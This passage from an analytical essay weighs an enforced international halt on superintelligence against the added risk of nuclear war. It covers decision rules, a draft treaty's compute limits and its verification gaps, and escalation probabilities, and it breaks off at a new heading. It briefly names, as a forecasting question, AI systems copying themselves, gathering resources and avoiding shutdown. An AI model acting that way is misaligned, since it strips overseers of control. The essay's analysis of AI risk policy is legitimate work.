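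The remedy is to move every estimate toward the benefit one would normally expect from such a policy, and to adjust noisier estimates more. Suppose policies usually have a net benefit near zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in some unit. An analyst estimates the benefit of stricter safety testing at 1, with a typical error of 0.5, and the benefit of an enforced halt at 3, with a typical error of 3. The correction multiplies each estimate by 1 ÷ (1 + error²), which reduces testing to 0.8 and the halt to 0.3, so testing now ranks first.

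This correction affects policies like the enforced halt most, because the halt's benefit is the product of p and r, and both are poorly known. Supporters of the halt can reply that ordinary policies are the wrong comparison for an unprecedented emergency. They can also apply the correction to the case for building superintelligence quickly, since estimates of the wealth or long life it might bring are at least as noisy.

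### When anyone can act alone

When several governments can each act without the others' consent, the most alarmed one decides, and it may be the most alarmed only because it has made the largest error. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that bombing a certain data center would be a mistake, and that each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should be bombed. If any of them can strike on its own judgment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 percent. If at least five have to agree, the chance of a strike is below 0.1 percent.

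The curse also applies to building superintelligence. If ten companies are able to build it and nine judge it too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead, so the least worried company decides for everyone on Earth. The curse is therefore at least as strong a reason for a collective halt as it is against one state enforcing a halt alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to give weight to the group's judgment instead of acting on their own. Yudkowsky's plan is partly consistent with that advice, because the strikes would come from an alliance of great powers that all believed in the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise calls for coordination among all the relevant governments. By the time such an alliance existed, something would have convinced governments that don't currently hold this view,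 and their leaders' estimates of p would be much higher than the medians in today's surveys.

The allies' agreement is more reassuring if they reached it independently. In 2003 the American and British governments both believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and both were wrong, partly because they were sharing intelligence. When two governments rely on the same briefing, their agreement is little more evidence than one government's judgment. The nuclear power that is still building AI presumably disagrees with the alliance, and nobody will have taken its view into account.

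### Moving toward the middle

When equally careful and well-informed people disagree, each has some reason to suspect their own estimate is wrong and move it toward the others'. Yudkowsky would deny that most survey respondents are as well informed as he is. Grace and colleagues did notice that researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. That might be because careful thought reveals the danger, or because people who find the idea frightening keep thinking about it.

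Near-certain estimates of extinction fall the most when the people who hold them concede even a little to those who disagree. Someone who puts the probability at 99 percent but gives equal weight to a skeptic's 3 percent ends up at 51 percent. If the halt removes half the danger, 51 percent is still high enough to justify a considerable risk of nuclear war, but under the earlier assumptions it is too low to justify a war that is certain to happen. Compromise also raises low estimates, so it doesn't support treating p as zero.

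The method of averaging also matters. The two camps in the institute's adversarial collaboration gave estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The simple average of these is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.5 percent. The break-even risk of war is roughly proportional to p, so the choice of average changes it by a factor of more than six.

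Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, favors the lower kind of answer. He argues that ordinary averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and he puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent. In the comments in *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers disagree about which average should be the default. A geometric mean makes sense if both camps are measuring the same quantity and their errors tend to multiply. If instead each camp has an even chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, and an expected-value calculation should use that number. The average risk can be too high even if the world is probably fairly safe.

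### Choosing without an agreed p

Some decision rules can be applied without a value for p. The best known is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Extinction is the worst outcome even with the halt, since the ban might fail or AI might later kill the survivors of a nuclear war, so the two options tie. If one assumes that the halt cannot fail and that any war leaves survivors, following the rule means choosing the halt however tiny p may be, which is a good reason not to trust the rule.

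Another rule is to pick the choice with the smaller worst-case regret, meaning how much worse it could turn out than the alternative. Suppose p is either 20 percent or 0.12 percent, the halt removes 30 percent of it, and a nuclear war would kill 60 percent of people, as in the earlier cases. If enforcement adds a 2 percent chance of war, rejecting the halt leads to about 397 million more expected deaths than adopting it if the high figure is right, and adopting it leads to about 93 million more if the low figure is right. The rule therefore favors the halt. If enforcement adds a 10 percent chance of war, the regret falls to 67 million for rejecting the halt and rises to 477 million for adopting it, so the rule favors rejecting it. With only two candidate values for p, this rule always gives the same verdict as averaging them with equal weight.

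Clear warnings may well come, which is a reason to wait for better evidence, but they may not settle the argument or come in time. In the 2026 survey described by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters expected warnings like these to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether AI systems can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown without help, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. And if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious error will be the last, the decisive evidence will come too late to use.

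Governments could lift a halt if the danger turned out to be small, but they could not reverse a nuclear war. This favors agreeing on a halt early and delaying any strike as long as possible, though how long they can wait depends on how close any country is to completing a superintelligence.

Supporters of a halt often argue from precaution that if a technology might irreversibly harm all of humanity, its makers should have to show that it is safe first. The principle is sensible, but it also applies to bombing a nuclear power's data center, which might do irreversible harm on an enormous scale and which the alliance could not show to be safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to superintelligence raises the danger of both war and losing control of AI. They want the United States to work on safety, alone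 and with others, and to avoid provoking such a race. Precaution supports this course, which reduces both dangers. If diplomacy fails and a nuclear power goes on building, precaution rules out both striking and doing nothing, so the alliance has to estimate p.

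## How much an enforced halt would lower the risk from AI

People who weigh nuclear war against extinction usually talk as if the halt would certainly prevent extinction, which puts r, the fraction of the AI danger that the halt removes, at or near 100 percent. Even the case modeled on Yudkowsky's view of the danger used only 50 percent, as an illustration. The real value depends on how long the halt lasts and what people do with the time.

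### The draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto. The agreement would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the training in writing. Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval. Some developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

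A second rule makes these limits enforceable. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The largest unmonitored cluster would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The authors admit that these numbers are guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that 16 chips is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

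The draft also bans research into stronger general-purpose AI, cheaper training and faster AI chips. Running existing models would stay legal, as would specialized work such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

The coalition would normally respond to a violation first with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Members would promise not to treat such an attack on themselves as aggression, but countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first and would remain a possible target.

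The later draft is weaker than the earlier one on surprise inspections. The earlier draft let a majority of a 15-member council order one. The later draft requires a unanimous vote of the council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. They would still spy on each other, which may be the most scrutiny that two great powers would accept.

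### What the threat of force adds

Much of this package works without airstrikes, so they should get credit only for the extra danger they remove. Suppose p is 10 percent, a treaty backed by sanctions alone removes 20 percent of the danger, and the threat of strikes raises that to 30 percent. The whole package lowers the probability of extinction by 3 percentage points, but the threat accounts for only one of them. If a war would kill 60 percent of people, as before, the break-even risk of war is 5.4 percent for the whole package and only about 1.8 percent for adding the threat to an existing treaty.

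Scher and his colleagues think the threat matters a great deal. They call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. Sanctions alone may not stop such leaders, as they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Any longer delay depends on making everyone else comply, though export controls and sanctions would help with that.

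In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control of AI under several policies. They rate it high under light regulation, low under a full halt, and in between where countries have no treaty but threaten to sabotage each other's projects. These ratings suggest that threats alone reduce the risk, but less than cooperation does. However, the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they do not include a halt without any threat of force, which would be needed to tell how much the threat adds.

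The threat of a strike could lower the risk without any strike if it deters countries from breaking the halt. If a country breaks it anyway, a strike would destroy chips and buildings, but the engineers may survive, their methods may be public, and copies of the trained model may be stored elsewhere. A country that can neither buy nor make new chips might lose years. A country with its own chip industry, which China is developing, could recover sooner.

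Iran's nuclear program is the closest precedent. In 2010 Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The program continued, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said he did not think anyone yet knew how effective the bombing had been. If a halt to AI development needed a new strike every few years, each strike would risk escalation.

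### What would weaken it

Better algorithms are probably the most serious threat to the halt. Scher and his colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over five years developers could match DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 10²² operations, and they would not need anyone's approval for the training. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

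The research ban exists to prevent this, but Scher calls verifying it one of the plan's big question marks. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough that inspectors could interview them and track where they work. That only helps while humans do the research. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors will have to know what the world's chips are computing, which is much harder. In August 2025 the draft said that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the research substantially, but models have improved enormously since then, so that judgment offers little reassurance now.

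Hidden chips are another problem. The draft agreement says a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. It describes finding 1,000 as uncertain and says finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, yet it sets the cap at 16. New chips would be easier to track because, Scher believes, about three factories make the main processors for all of them. But a government that sees a treaty coming has time to hide some chips before inspectors arrive.

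A treaty also cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these are freely available. The draft would ban further training on them beyond 10²³ operations, which is enough only if none of them is already dangerous. The later a halt begins, the more capable the models in circulation will be, so r probably shrinks with each year of delay.

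The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some idea of how well an enforced halt might hold. It probably kept the number of nuclear powers well below what it would have been, but India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it and have the bomb, and North Korea left and built one. That is a decent record for nuclear weapons, but according to the draft, even one such failure with superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft argues that its plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but concedes that the plan may not last as long as it needs to.

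### Delay is not prevention

Suppose the halt collapses after twenty years and still nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. People have gained twenty years of life, which is worth a lot. But if AI is as likely as before to cause extinction in the end, r is zero. For r to be above zero, the halt has to last indefinitely or researchers have to use the time to make superintelligence safer.

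r could even be negative. Bostrom lists ways a pause might backfire. Development could move into military programs or to less scrupulous countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden jump in capability that is riskier than steady progress would have been. If the halt makes extinction more likely, no added risk of war is worth accepting for its sake.

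A simple way to estimate r is to multiply the chance that the halt holds long enough by the share of the danger that safety research removes in that time. This assumes a halt that fails early does not reduce the danger. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about a nuclear war and its survivors.

| Chance the halt holds | Danger removed if it holds | r | Break-even risk at p = 10% | Break-even risk at p = 95% |
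|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.7% | None: the halt wins at any q |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 5.4% | None |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 1.8% | None |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.19% | 27% |

Someone who puts p at 10 percent and assumes a perfect halt should accept up to a one-in-six chance of nuclear war. The limit drops to about one in 55 if the halt is likely to fail and would remove less than half the danger even if it held (third row). The value of r matters much less to someone who is nearly certain of extinction (last column).

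Supporters of a halt reply that decades might be enough. Barnett and Scher want it to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". The draft agreement has no end date. Lifting the restrictions would be considered once safety researchers had a years-long record of solving the relevant problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. According to the proposal, a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, and leaders can always end a long halt early. Scher says that trying to stay ahead of China instead would leave only a couple of months for the same safety research. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help with the problem. That plan would take decades because those people would first have to be born and grow up.

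Decades of research might not help much without the dangerous systems to study. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once such a system exists and researchers can test it, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly. If he is right, each year of an early halt would add little safety. Scher replies that nobody knows where the danger starts. He compares the race to driving toward a cliff in fog, where a driver can't rely on braking at the last moment because he can't see the edge. This is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't show that researchers who stop early will find a solution.

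### What delay costs

A halt also postpones whatever good superintelligence would do. Scher and his colleagues accept that the halt they propose would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Delaying medical advances could do far more harm. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, which comes to 1.24 billion over twenty years.

Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived at the start of a twenty-year halt and, if it went well, would have prevented a fifth of the deaths during those years. With p at 10 percent, the delay causes about 220 million expected deaths, and a halt that removes 30 percent of the danger prevents 240 million. The net benefit is so small that it would justify almost no risk of war. With p at 95 percent, the same delay causes about 12 million expected deaths, because superintelligence would have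 been so unlikely to go well, while a halt that removes half the danger prevents 3.8 billion. Deaths from delay are therefore a strong objection to a halt for people who think the danger is modest, but they give Yudkowsky almost no reason to oppose one.

Bostrom's models of when to launch lead to a similar split. The simplest one keeps his figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch and assumes that people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year before it. If safety research cuts the remaining risk of a fatal launch by 10 percent each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when that risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would lose about as many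 lives as it saved.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay depends on the initial risk. At 10 percent, it is best to launch immediately. At 50 percent the best delay is about nine years, and at 95 percent about fifteen. With Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk, the model therefore supports a long delay, though not a permanent one. If research lowered the risk by only 1 percent a year, launching would still be best under the model with a 69 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

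Few people would agree to such a launch. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, a 58-year-old mathematician, worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse on balance.

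His results also depend on what medicine can do without superintelligence. He grants that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer launch, since most people alive now could still expect to see it. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The draft agreement leaves medical AI legal, so a halt would not have to prevent such a breakthrough, and every life that medicine saved in the meantime would reduce the harm from the delay.

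## How much enforcement would raise the risk of nuclear war

The break-even figures are ceilings on q, the probability of nuclear war that enforcement adds. For someone who puts p at 10 percent and r at 30 percent, the ceiling is 5.4 percent. It is very hard to know whether the real q is below that, because no country has ever bombed a data center in a nuclear-armed state to stop an AI project. We can still estimate q by splitting the path from enforcement to nuclear war into steps, guessing the probability of each, and checking the guesses against forecasts and past attacks.

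### The chain

Enforcement ends in a full nuclear exchange only if a state defies the halt, diplomacy fails, the allies carry out a strike, the target retaliates with nuclear weapons, and the exchange grows to involve most of a large arsenal. The table covers the first twenty years of a halt. The probability for each step is a guess and assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | North Korea: low | Middle | High | Great power: low | Middle | High |
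|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state defies the halt | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Diplomacy fails | 20% | 40% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| The allies strike | 30% | 50% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| The target retaliates with nuclear weapons | 2% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The exchange becomes full | 1% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| **Chance of nuclear retaliation** | 0.012% | 0.6% | 13% | 0.0075% | 0.6% | 14% |
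| **Chance of a full exchange** | 0.00012% | 0.03% | 2.7% | 0.00075% | 0.24% | 12% |

With the middle guesses, the chance of nuclear retaliation happens to be the same for both targets. The allies are more likely to risk bombing North Korea, but a great power is more likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A full exchange is eight times as likely with the great power, because North Korea has too few bombs to fight one on its own, so China or Russia would have to join in.

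Only the bottom row can be compared with the earlier break-even risks, which were calculated for a war that kills 60 percent of humanity. A war that ended after a few North Korean bombs would kill far fewer people. The two middle values in the bottom row add up to 0.27 percent. That is far below the break-even risk of 5.4 percent, but above the 0.17 percent that someone with a p of 1 percent and an r of 10 percent could accept. The high guesses add up to about 14 percent, which is above both break-even risks.

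For the great power, the high result is about 15,000 times the low one. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because all five guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a reasonable range for a full exchange with a great power is roughly 0.02 to 1.4 percent. But they may not be independent. A government that defies the halt and then ignores every warning has shown unusual determination, so it is also more likely to retaliate. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to people who multiply probabilities together to get a low estimate of AI extinction, and it is equally strong here.

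The risk is higher for a president about to order a strike on a great power, who can no longer count on the first three steps not happening. On the middle guesses, the remaining risk of a full exchange is 20 percent of 40 percent, or 8 percent. A person could therefore support adopting the policy when the risk is 0.24 percent but refuse to carry it out when the risk is 8 percent, unless the project looked much more dangerous by then. If the other side expects that refusal, the threat will not deter it. Making a strike less likely lowers q, but it also lowers r, the fraction of the danger that the halt removes.

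The table assumes only one strike on each target. If a great power rebuilt after each strike and the allies struck five times, with an 8 percent risk of a full exchange each time, the total risk would be about 34 percent.

### What forecasters expect

The largest survey of experts on nuclear war is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Respondents estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 percent among 110 experts, 1 percent among 41 superforecasters and 10 percent among a sample of the American public. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 1 to 18.5 percent.

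None of these figures is an estimate of q, because they describe the risk in a world with no enforced halt. The same survey's forecasts of how a conventional conflict would change the risk are more relevant. The median expert thought that fighting between the United States and Russia that killed at least 500 people by 2030 would multiply the risk by 3.1. The multiplier was 1.8 for fighting between the United States and China, and 1.7 for the United States and North Korea. Applied to the 5 percent baseline, these multipliers add about 10, 4 and 3.5 percentage points. The superforecasters' multipliers were similar, but their baseline was lower, so the same conflicts add only 1 or 2 points.

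So for a great power, a risk of 8 percent from the strike onward is within the experts' range and well above the superforecasters'. The comparison is rough, because a strike on a data center might kill far fewer than 500 people, but bombing a rival's homeland may be more provocative than a deadly clash at sea. The multipliers also reflect more than the effects of the fighting, since someone who learns that two countries have fought also learns that relations were worse than they seemed.

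Experts may overestimate the risk of nuclear attack. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and no attack occurred. This is weak evidence of overestimation, since an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

The low estimates in a newer study of conflict with China should not reassure anyone who is planning a strike on Chinese soil. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3 percent, and at only 2 percent if China takes Taiwan by force. In its model, the chance is 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 percent if it doesn't, and a Chinese takeover of Taiwan makes deployment 38 percent likely. Weighting 3.4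 and 1.1 by those odds gives the 2 percent. A war over Taiwan therefore raises the nuclear risk in this model only by making deployment more likely, and it is hard to believe that the fighting itself would add nothing.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate the individual steps of escalation. In three workshops in 2024, 36 experts judged how hypothetical crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate after 25 people had died. For one of the China crises, their estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied such a war after about eleven seconds, and another's only after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Some participants who gave the smallest numbers probably just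 meant "never". Even so, experts on escalation are far from agreeing on an estimate.

Participants agreed somewhat more about what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use in the region and least likely to reach an American state. This supports a probability below 50 percent for the last step. Participants also thought the first use was most likely to be a test or a demonstration, and the study counted any detonation outside a country's own territory as nuclear use. Some of the nuclear retaliation in the chain might therefore kill nobody.

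The scenarios, published under the same title (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton 2025), resemble a strike on North Korea more than a strike on a great power. In two of the four North Korean crises, allied forces attack North Korean soil with conventional weapons. One attack destroys an air-defense battery that had fired on allied aircraft, and the other hits the air force headquarters and a palace of the Kim family. None of the four Chinese crises includes an American strike on Chinese soil, so the participants given those crises never judged the situation that matters most for q.

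### Past strikes on nuclear programs

Supporters of enforcement often point to attacks on nuclear programs that did not lead to a wider war. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, did not strike back at the time. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and Syria did not retaliate. After the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and killed no one.

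These cases show that a government may absorb an attack on a project it values highly. They provide almost no evidence about nuclear retaliation, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The calm after the strikes on Iran was also brief. By March 2026, American aircraft were attacking Iran again, this time in a much larger war.

Israel did not publicly admit its attack in Syria until 2018, and Syria denied that the target was a reactor. The silence let Syria's president avoid a humiliation that might have forced him to respond. An alliance enforcing a halt would have to make its threat public, since the threat deters other countries only if they know about it. That publicity would make it much harder for a leader whose country was attacked to pretend that nothing had happened.

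Governments have also considered such strikes and decided against them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. It attacked neither country, and both went on to build the bomb. As far as is publicly known, no country has bombed a rival's weapons program once the rival had working weapons. That is a reason to give the third step a low probability, at least for a great power.

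### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Attacks on countries that do have nuclear weapons are better evidence. Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025 its drones damaged long-range bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces, at bases as far away as Siberia. India bombed targets in Pakistan, including air bases, in May 2025, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025. All three countries attacked responded with conventional weapons.

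Russia did not use nuclear weapons even though the attack on its bombers came close to meeting its published conditions for doing so. Its nuclear policy, which Kwong and colleagues reprint, says it may use them if an adversary attacks important sites and thereby threatens its ability to retaliate. In March 2022, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* forecast that both Russia and NATO would probably use nuclear weapons in response to what they saw as a direct attack. Ukraine is not in NATO, so its attacks don't quite test that forecast, but they show that a nuclear power can suffer serious attacks on its own territory without using nuclear weapons. Even if a strike on a data center were sure to start a war, as it would be according to VICE, that war would not necessarily be nuclear.

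How much this lowers the estimate depends on the number of cases. Suppose there have been ten comparable attacks. If each had a 25 percent chance of bringing a nuclear response, there would be only about a 6 percent chance that none did, so the true risk per attack is probably below 25 percent. At 10 percent per attack, the chance of no nuclear response rises to 35 percent, which would be unsurprising. The record is therefore evidence against the high guesses in the table, but it is too short to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent one.

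Attackers also avoid the targets they think most likely to bring a nuclear response, so the record of past attacks makes a new kind of attack look safer than it would be. In the fall of 2022, American intelligence reportedly judged that Vladimir Putin was 50 percent likely to order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew, so that judgment was never tested. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States hesitated to give Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it feared escalation.

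None of the attackers was a coalition of the world's strongest countries ordering a government to give up a project it might think essential to its survival. That difference could make nuclear retaliation more likely than the record suggests. But one data center is a narrow target, and the allies could truthfully say they wanted nothing else.

For North Korea, the greatest danger may be that its leaders would mistake a strike on a data center for an attempt to kill them. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that a 2022 law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the leader's command of the weapons. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* interprets the law as also meant to deter attacks on critical military infrastructure, which might well include a data center that the army uses. IBTimes UK's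 *Launch to Whom?*, an article on a newer North Korean policy of automatic retaliation, quotes an analyst who thinks the American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership have terrified the North Korean government. Such laws are partly bluff, meant to frighten enemies, but a government that fears its leaders are about to be killed has little time to work out what an incoming missile is aimed at. Yudkowsky expects North Korea would hold back, but that depends on its knowing that the target is only a data center.

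### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the closest a great power has come to bombing another's forces to stop a strategic project. The Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to destroy them from the air. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. The Soviets withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

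Kennedy's advisers argued about something very like r and q. According to a history of the crisis quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, the hawks wanted whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted whatever kept the risk of nuclear war lowest. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. He was willing to run a large risk over a threat much smaller than extinction, which shows at least that leaders sometimes make the kind of choice Yudkowsky wants.

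The hawks also did not know how large their risk was. Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. An American invasion might well have followed the airstrikes, and the invading troops would have faced those weapons. Allies planning to bomb a data center would also misjudge their risk if they were wrong about who controlled the target country's nuclear weapons or what orders those people had.

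The Cuban missile crisis offers mixed evidence about whether an enforcement strike would lead to nuclear war. Both governments stepped back when war looked likely, but they were able to partly because Kennedy had not bombed anything. The missiles were also in Cuba rather than the Soviet Union, and the United States had a bargain to offer. A state that believes superintelligence will make it safe forever may not want anything the allies could offer in exchange.

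### War without a halt

Even without a halt, states might attack data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a great power to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and get them killed. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage would start with spying and secret tampering, and might escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers and the power plants that supply them. If those failed, states might bomb the data centers or threaten other targets.

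Hendrycks and colleagues think that bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to build data centers far from cities and to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war. If this works, a world without a halt could be fairly peaceful. If it doesn't, governments carry out the same strikes without a treaty defining what is forbidden or inspectors to check whether a strike is needed.

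Rendall and colleagues are less sure that either side would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk such a war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast. A halt would weaken leaders' reluctance to attack, and in that respect make a strike more likely, because the treaty would already have declared the project a mortal threat.

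An AI race could lead to war even if no one bombs a data center. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that AI could find a country's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the country unable to retaliate. A government that feared this might fire early in a crisis, even if it was wrong. Competition over AI also gives the United States and China another reason to fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

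Biddle (2026), in the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species." His account relies on the CNN story, which established that an analyst's chatbot error got as far as military planning. Officials caught the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Nobody reported that China knew of the plan, or that either country put nuclear forces on alert, so Biddle is guessing that boarding the ship could have led to nuclear war.

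The same kind of mistake could happen when enforcing the halt, because a strike would also depend on intelligence about equipment that a foreign government is trying to hide. If analysts can mistake a ship's cargo for parts of a nuclear weapons program, they can also mistake a bank's computers for an illegal AI project. Bombing the wrong building in China would carry most of the risks of bombing the right one and would not make anyone safer from AI.

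### When q is negative

Because q is a net figure, any war risk that the halt removes by ending the race must be subtracted from the 0.27 percent that the middle guesses give for enforcement. Without a halt, one great power might attack another's data centers. Suppose such an attack has the same 8 percent chance of ending in a full exchange, and that the halt would prevent it. Then q is negative if the chance of an attack without a halt is above about 3.4 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, the race adds a 0.8 percent risk of nuclear war and q is about minus 0.5 percent, so the halt reduces the danger of nuclear war as well as the danger from AI. If it is 1 percent, q is about plus 0.2 percent. With the high guesses for every step, the chance of an attack without a halt would have to be above about 36 percent for q to be negative.

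A halt might also make war less likely by getting hostile governments to talk. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that a secure crisis line connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. That is three times the middle estimate of the risk that enforcement would cause a full exchange, although the superforecasters put the reduction at only 0.1 points. Supporters can't credit the halt with all of this reduction, since governments could set up a crisis line without one. If the United States and China signed a treaty and stayed at peace, supporters should also be careful about crediting the halt, because two countries able to agree on so much would probably have been less likely to fight anyway.

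The sign of q therefore depends heavily on who joins. If the United States, China and Russia all take part and comply, the race between them ends and the most likely targets of enforcement are small states, so q could quite plausibly be negative. If one of the three refuses and keeps building, its defiance is certain rather than 30 percent likely, which raises the middle estimate for a full exchange with that country from 0.24 to 0.8 percent and the high estimate from 12 to 19 percent. The race would also continue, so the halt would remove less risk to offset the risk that enforcement adds.

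## How many people a nuclear war would kill

The harm that enforcement might do depends on the chance of a nuclear war and on d, the fraction of living people the war would kill. In the earlier cases, d was 60 percent. For a war between the United States and Russia, d could be from about 5 to about 80 percent, depending mostly on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere and what the survivors would then eat.

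### Deaths from the explosions

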